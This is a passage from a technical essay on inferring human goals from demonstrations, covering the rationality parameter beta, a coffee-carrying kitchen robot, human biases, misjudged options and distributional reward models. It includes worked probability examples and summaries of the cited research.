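Asking the same question twice exposes a careless annotator, because she contradicts herself. A robot that gets one low β from one demonstration has no repetition to go on, and the cause may be neither carelessness nor a gap in its features. At least four things can lower β:

| Cause | Example in the kitchen | What would help |
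|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | The owner carries the cup round her own body, which the robot has no feature for | Learning the feature |
| Carelessness | Her hand slips | Giving the demonstration less weight |
| Systematic bias | She plans only a few centimetres ahead and has to double back round the laptop | A model of how she plans |
| Wrong idea of her options | She tilts the cup because she can't turn the robot's wrist and move its arm at the same time | Comparing her path with paths she could have managed |

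The robot wastes her time if it asks for feature traces in the last three cases, and it discards good evidence if it gives the demonstration less weight in the first case.

Bobu and colleagues concede that their method cannot tell a wrong hypothesis space, such as one that lacks a feature, from a wrong observation model, which includes cases where the person is biased or has limited options. This mostly causes false alarms. A rich hypothesis space can also make a missing feature look like slight noise, which causes misses, and they consider this problem more serious.

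### Three trips with the cup

In the three-path example, paths A, B and C had costs of 0, 1 and 1 under hypothesis 1, and 1, 0 and 1 under hypothesis 2. The robot considered β values of 0.1, 1 and 10. Suppose it now watches three trips instead of one. A careless owner takes A, B and C in turn, while an owner who wants the cup away from her lap takes C every time.

| Trips | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
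|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 59% | 41% | under 0.0001% |
| C, C, C | 78% | 22% | under 0.0001% |

The robot's belief favors a low β for both owners. The owner who knows exactly what she wants even looks noisier than the careless owner, because each hypothesis can explain one of the careless owner's trips but none of hers.

Suppose we add hypothesis 3, that she wants the cup away from her body, with costs of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. At β = 10 it gives the trips C, C, C a probability of about 0.9997, while no earlier combination gave them more than 0.033. If the robot starts again with equal probability on all nine combinations, it ends with 94% on hypothesis 3 and 76% on β = 10 after these trips. Hypothesis 3 fits the trips A, B, C exactly as badly as the other two hypotheses do, so the split between β = 0.1 and β = 1 stays at 59 to 41.

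Consistent choices thus distinguish the determined owner from the careless one, but only once the robot has the right candidate. When there are only three paths, it is easy to see that someone took the same one three times. Two movements of a real arm are never identical, so the robot has to know in what respect they are alike, which is what the missing feature would measure.

Consistent choices also don't show that a feature is missing, because carelessness is the only one of the four causes that produces no pattern. Suppose path C is the only one the owner can steer. Then the probability of C, C, C is 1 whatever she wants, slightly higher than under hypothesis 3.

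### Mistakes that repeat

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight departures from perfect planning, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. In one set of tests, the simulated people moved through artificial worlds with ten states, and the robot had to work out which of 64 reward functions they were pursuing.

When the robot treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences about biased people were far worse than with the correct model. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the person's behavior and keep its prior. For example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead in a small grid walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't see a larger one further off. The robot concludes that she values the nearby reward almost as much as the larger one. Her walk isn't erratic, so an estimate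 of β would probably be high. A bias can therefore lower the estimate of β, but it can also make the robot confident in a wrong conclusion.

Fixing β at 10 may exaggerate the harm, because a robot that inferred β could have lowered its estimate where the fit was poor and stayed near its prior. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration recovered most of the loss for one mixture of biases.

Even an imperfect model of a person's bias can help the robot. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did a robot that confused two kinds of short-sightedness: planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting later rewards too steeply.

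A biased person can be more informative than a rational one once the robot has the right model of them. In a simulated merging task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead drove much the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Her driving gave the robot about half of the information it needed to identify the reward function. A robot that treated her leaving the road as noise would discard her most informative action.

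All these people were simulated, and the researchers told the robot the type of bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* attempts to learn the bias from data, and Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version promising. But according to Chan and colleagues, the method had very little advantage over assuming Boltzmann noise, which its developers attributed to their neural network being more brittle than exact planning.

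### What the person could have done

The robot's guess about a person's options can also be wrong. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of somebody who steers a robot arm with a joystick and wants it to carry coffee upright, but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of it.

Suppose the robot believes she could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee. It considers two goals, spilling as little as possible and spilling as much as possible, with a reward difference of one unit between the extremes, and it assumes β = 5. She spills 75%. She would do this with probability 1.7% if she wanted to avoid spilling and 20.5% if she wanted to spill, so the robot becomes 92% sure that she wants to spill. Each further 75% spill multiplies the odds by 12. If the robot knew that she could only spill 75% or 100%, the first 75% spill would instead make it 78% sure that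 she wants to avoid spilling.

The kitchen robot's weights could not be negative, so it could not have represented spilling as a goal. With the five options above, it would have found that β = 0 fit best, because her choice spilled more than the average option. It might then have asked her to teach it a feature it already had.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the extreme case of a perfectly rational person, a robot that overestimates her options becomes too confident and can end up certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them is too cautious and at worst learns nothing. They recommend erring toward underestimating her options.

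The robot can't wait for her to demonstrate everything she can do, because she is trying to show her best. If her only options are to tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and her β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that she will turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead generates alternatives from her demonstrations. It adds small random deviations to them, and looks for similar paths that need fewer joystick commands and similar paths on which the commands change less.

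Ten students tested the method on a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. The researchers made each of the three tasks difficult, for instance by coupling the arm's movement to the tilt of a cup. The robot learned more accurate rewards than either a robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything or one that used only the random deviations. Participants also rated it higher (p < 0.01). Because the researchers created the difficulties, the study doesn't show how well the generated alternatives match the limits of a person with a disability.

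This remedy makes missing features harder to detect. A robot that compares the owner's path only with similar or clumsier ones will usually find her fairly rational. In the extreme case where her own path is the only option, its probability is 1 for every θ and β, so the robot's belief about β never changes, whatever feature is missing.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some of a robot's errors about which options a person had are very harmful, while others do no harm on average. It suggests that the robot could look for human input that is implausible given the options it assumed, then check those options with the person. A low β could trigger this check. Asking the owner whether she could have steered the cup to the left of the laptop takes a few seconds, while teaching the robot a feature takes about ten traces.

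### Why watching is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot cannot infer both a person's goals and her particular kind of irrationality from observations alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. They assume that the robot already knows what she would do in every situation, so more observations would not help.

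For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner links the two. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. If the owner takes path C every time, at least three descriptions fit perfectly:

- She has no preferences and takes C regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does and does it perfectly.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and always chooses the worst option.

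The Boltzmann model can represent the last description directly. Reversing the sign of every cost and of β leaves all predictions unchanged. The model therefore also gives C, C, C a probability of 0.9997 for an owner who wants the cup over her lap and has a β of −10. The robot excludes this owner only because its designer did not allow β to be negative.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this does not help. Given the true planner and reward, a short extra piece of code can run the planner on the reward, record the behaviour and repackage it as any of the three descriptions above, so these are at most slightly more complicated than the truth. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus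 signs, so the person's true goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

The argument is weakest where Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true description is much more complicated than the absurd ones. They point to biases such as anchoring, where irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A true planner would have to contain many such details. But the behaviour contains them too, and the shortest way to describe it may well be in terms of what people want and how they plan. The true description would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but simplicity still would not favour it, and the reversed goal would still tie with the real one.

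Another objection is that the argument would also apply to physics. Physicists manage even though anyone can split the history of the world into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways. But a physicist who only wants predictions loses nothing by choosing a strange split that predicts equally well. The same is true of the drone, which needs to know where a person will walk but not why. The kitchen robot, however, has to adopt the owner's goal and act on it in new situations, where the three descriptions would have it do quite different things.

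Armstrong and Mindermann consider Boltzmann noise too strong an assumption and simplicity too weak, but they hope that something in between will work. They propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can derive these from behaviour alone. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the rough type of bias is often enough, which suggests that the assumptions need not be very detailed.

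The confidence estimate can still work despite the theorem because it already relies on assumptions of this kind, including a short list of features and a β that is never negative. But the owner's behaviour cannot confirm those assumptions, so the robot needs other evidence for them.

### Varying the situation

For a rich hypothesis space, Bobu and colleagues propose collecting more varied data, because a wrong hypothesis that fits one demonstration should eventually fail on another. Suppose a robot has 100 wrong hypotheses, and each has an independent 30% chance of fitting the owner's path in any given layout of the kitchen. After one layout, about 30 of them still fit. After five different layouts, the expected number is 0.24. Five demonstrations in the same layout would leave about 30, just as the correlation between laptop and body persisted as long as neither moved.

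Varied input can also help separate the four causes if the robot changes the right thing. When the owner moves her chair, a preference about her own body moves with her, while a limit on how she can steer the arm probably does not. The robot can also show her two finished paths and ask which is better, so that she doesn't have to produce either. If she always steers along C but picks A from the screen, the problem was her options when steering. If she still picks C, a missing feature is more likely, though a bias could affect both answers. Calibration on a known goal measures her carelessness. Bobu and colleagues leave open how a robot should ask for varied input, and they warn that the robot will also need to show people what it has learned.

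### Adding a candidate feature

A robot with a candidate feature can test whether adding it improves the model. It calculates how probable the observed choices are on average over all combinations of θ and β in the smaller model, does the same for the larger one, and divides. For the three paths, with hypothesis 3 as the addition, the ratios are:

| Trips | Larger model's probability ÷ smaller model's |
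|---|---|
| C | 1.9 |
| C, C, C | 10 |
| C five times | 92 |
| A, B, C | 1 |
| A, A, A | 0.7 |

The average includes every hypothesis in the model, good or bad, so an unnecessary feature lowers it. For example, if the owner takes path A three times, the smaller model explains this better. Comparing averages is therefore a stricter test than checking whether the best β has gone up, because the best β can rise whenever the robot has one more hypothesis to choose from.

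Bobu and colleagues came close to this comparison when they recalculated β̂ for recorded pushes, but they already knew which feature each person was correcting. They suggest that a robot whose β is low for every θ could switch to a more expressive hypothesis space, which would require more data and computation.

The ratios are only valid if the candidate feature was defined before the robot saw the choices. A person who picks at random among three paths has a one in nine chance of taking the same path three times in a row, and a one in 81 chance of taking it five times. If the robot sees three identical choices and then invents a feature that favours the repeated path, the ratio will be about 10 even though the person had no preference. Language models that propose a feature after comparing two paths make this error more likely, because they can give a plausible reason for almost any difference.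 The robot can guard against it by testing each new feature on choices that were not used to propose it.

A good ratio does not prove that the feature is real, either. If the owner can only steer along path C, hypothesis 3 gets the same strong support. To consider that explanation, the robot would have to include a model with limited options among the candidates. The probabilities of that model and hypothesis 3 would be so close that the robot could tell them apart only if the situation changed.

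### Modelling the disagreement itself

A system can also model how much people's judgements vary without determining why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) does this for the reward models used to train chatbots. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgement but is not part of the model's input, including a missing variable, the annotator's identity, a mixture of criteria and random error.

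An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, it ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an answer to an alternative. The Borda count ignores how strong those preferences are. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users don't need to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth −1 unit to 80% of users and 20 units to the rest. Its average value is 3.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the model learns to leave it out. If it were worth only one unit to the minority, the average would be −0.6, but the comparisons would be the same. They also prove that no method can always rank answers by their average value from such comparisons, however many it gets.

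Their method gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) ÷ √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Dividing by the square root has much the same effect as multiplying by β, except that each pair of answers gets its own scaling factor. If the means differ by 1, people choose the better answer 92% of the time when both σ values are 0.5 and 64% of the time when both are 2.

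The designer can then calculate r², the share of all variation in scores that the answers themselves account for. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons in which annotators judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The second version of the method replaces the bell curve with a list of possible scores and a probability for each.

| Training data | r², bell curve | r², list of scores |
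|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, mixing criteria lowered r², even though nobody had labelled the mixture. But careless annotators would lower r² too, since random error also counts as hidden context. Like β, r² has no absolute scale. A value of 0.53 meant mixed data in one version and unmixed data in the other, so to interpret a value, a designer needs comparable data known to follow a single criterion.

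Checking which options have the most variation is more informative. In a simulation with options from 0 to 1, a hidden variable affected only the options from 0.8 upwards, and the method gave wide distributions only to those options. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that designers examine such cases by hand. They also prove that, under mild conditions, noise that is independent and identically distributed across options doesn't change their ranking by average score, so uneven variation is more worrying. But uneven variation doesn't prove that a variable is missing, because some options are harder to judge than others.

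The distributions also allow a cautious response that doesn't depend on the cause. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution and tested this on jailbreak prompts, which trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. The list-of-scores version with the cautious rule did so for 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

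The drone shows the same kind of caution when it widens its predictions around a person who swerves. A kitchen robot could likewise avoid any path that some of its owner's choices are strong evidence against. It would keep hot coffee away from her lap more often without identifying the reason, but it would also avoid places she had steered around only by accident.
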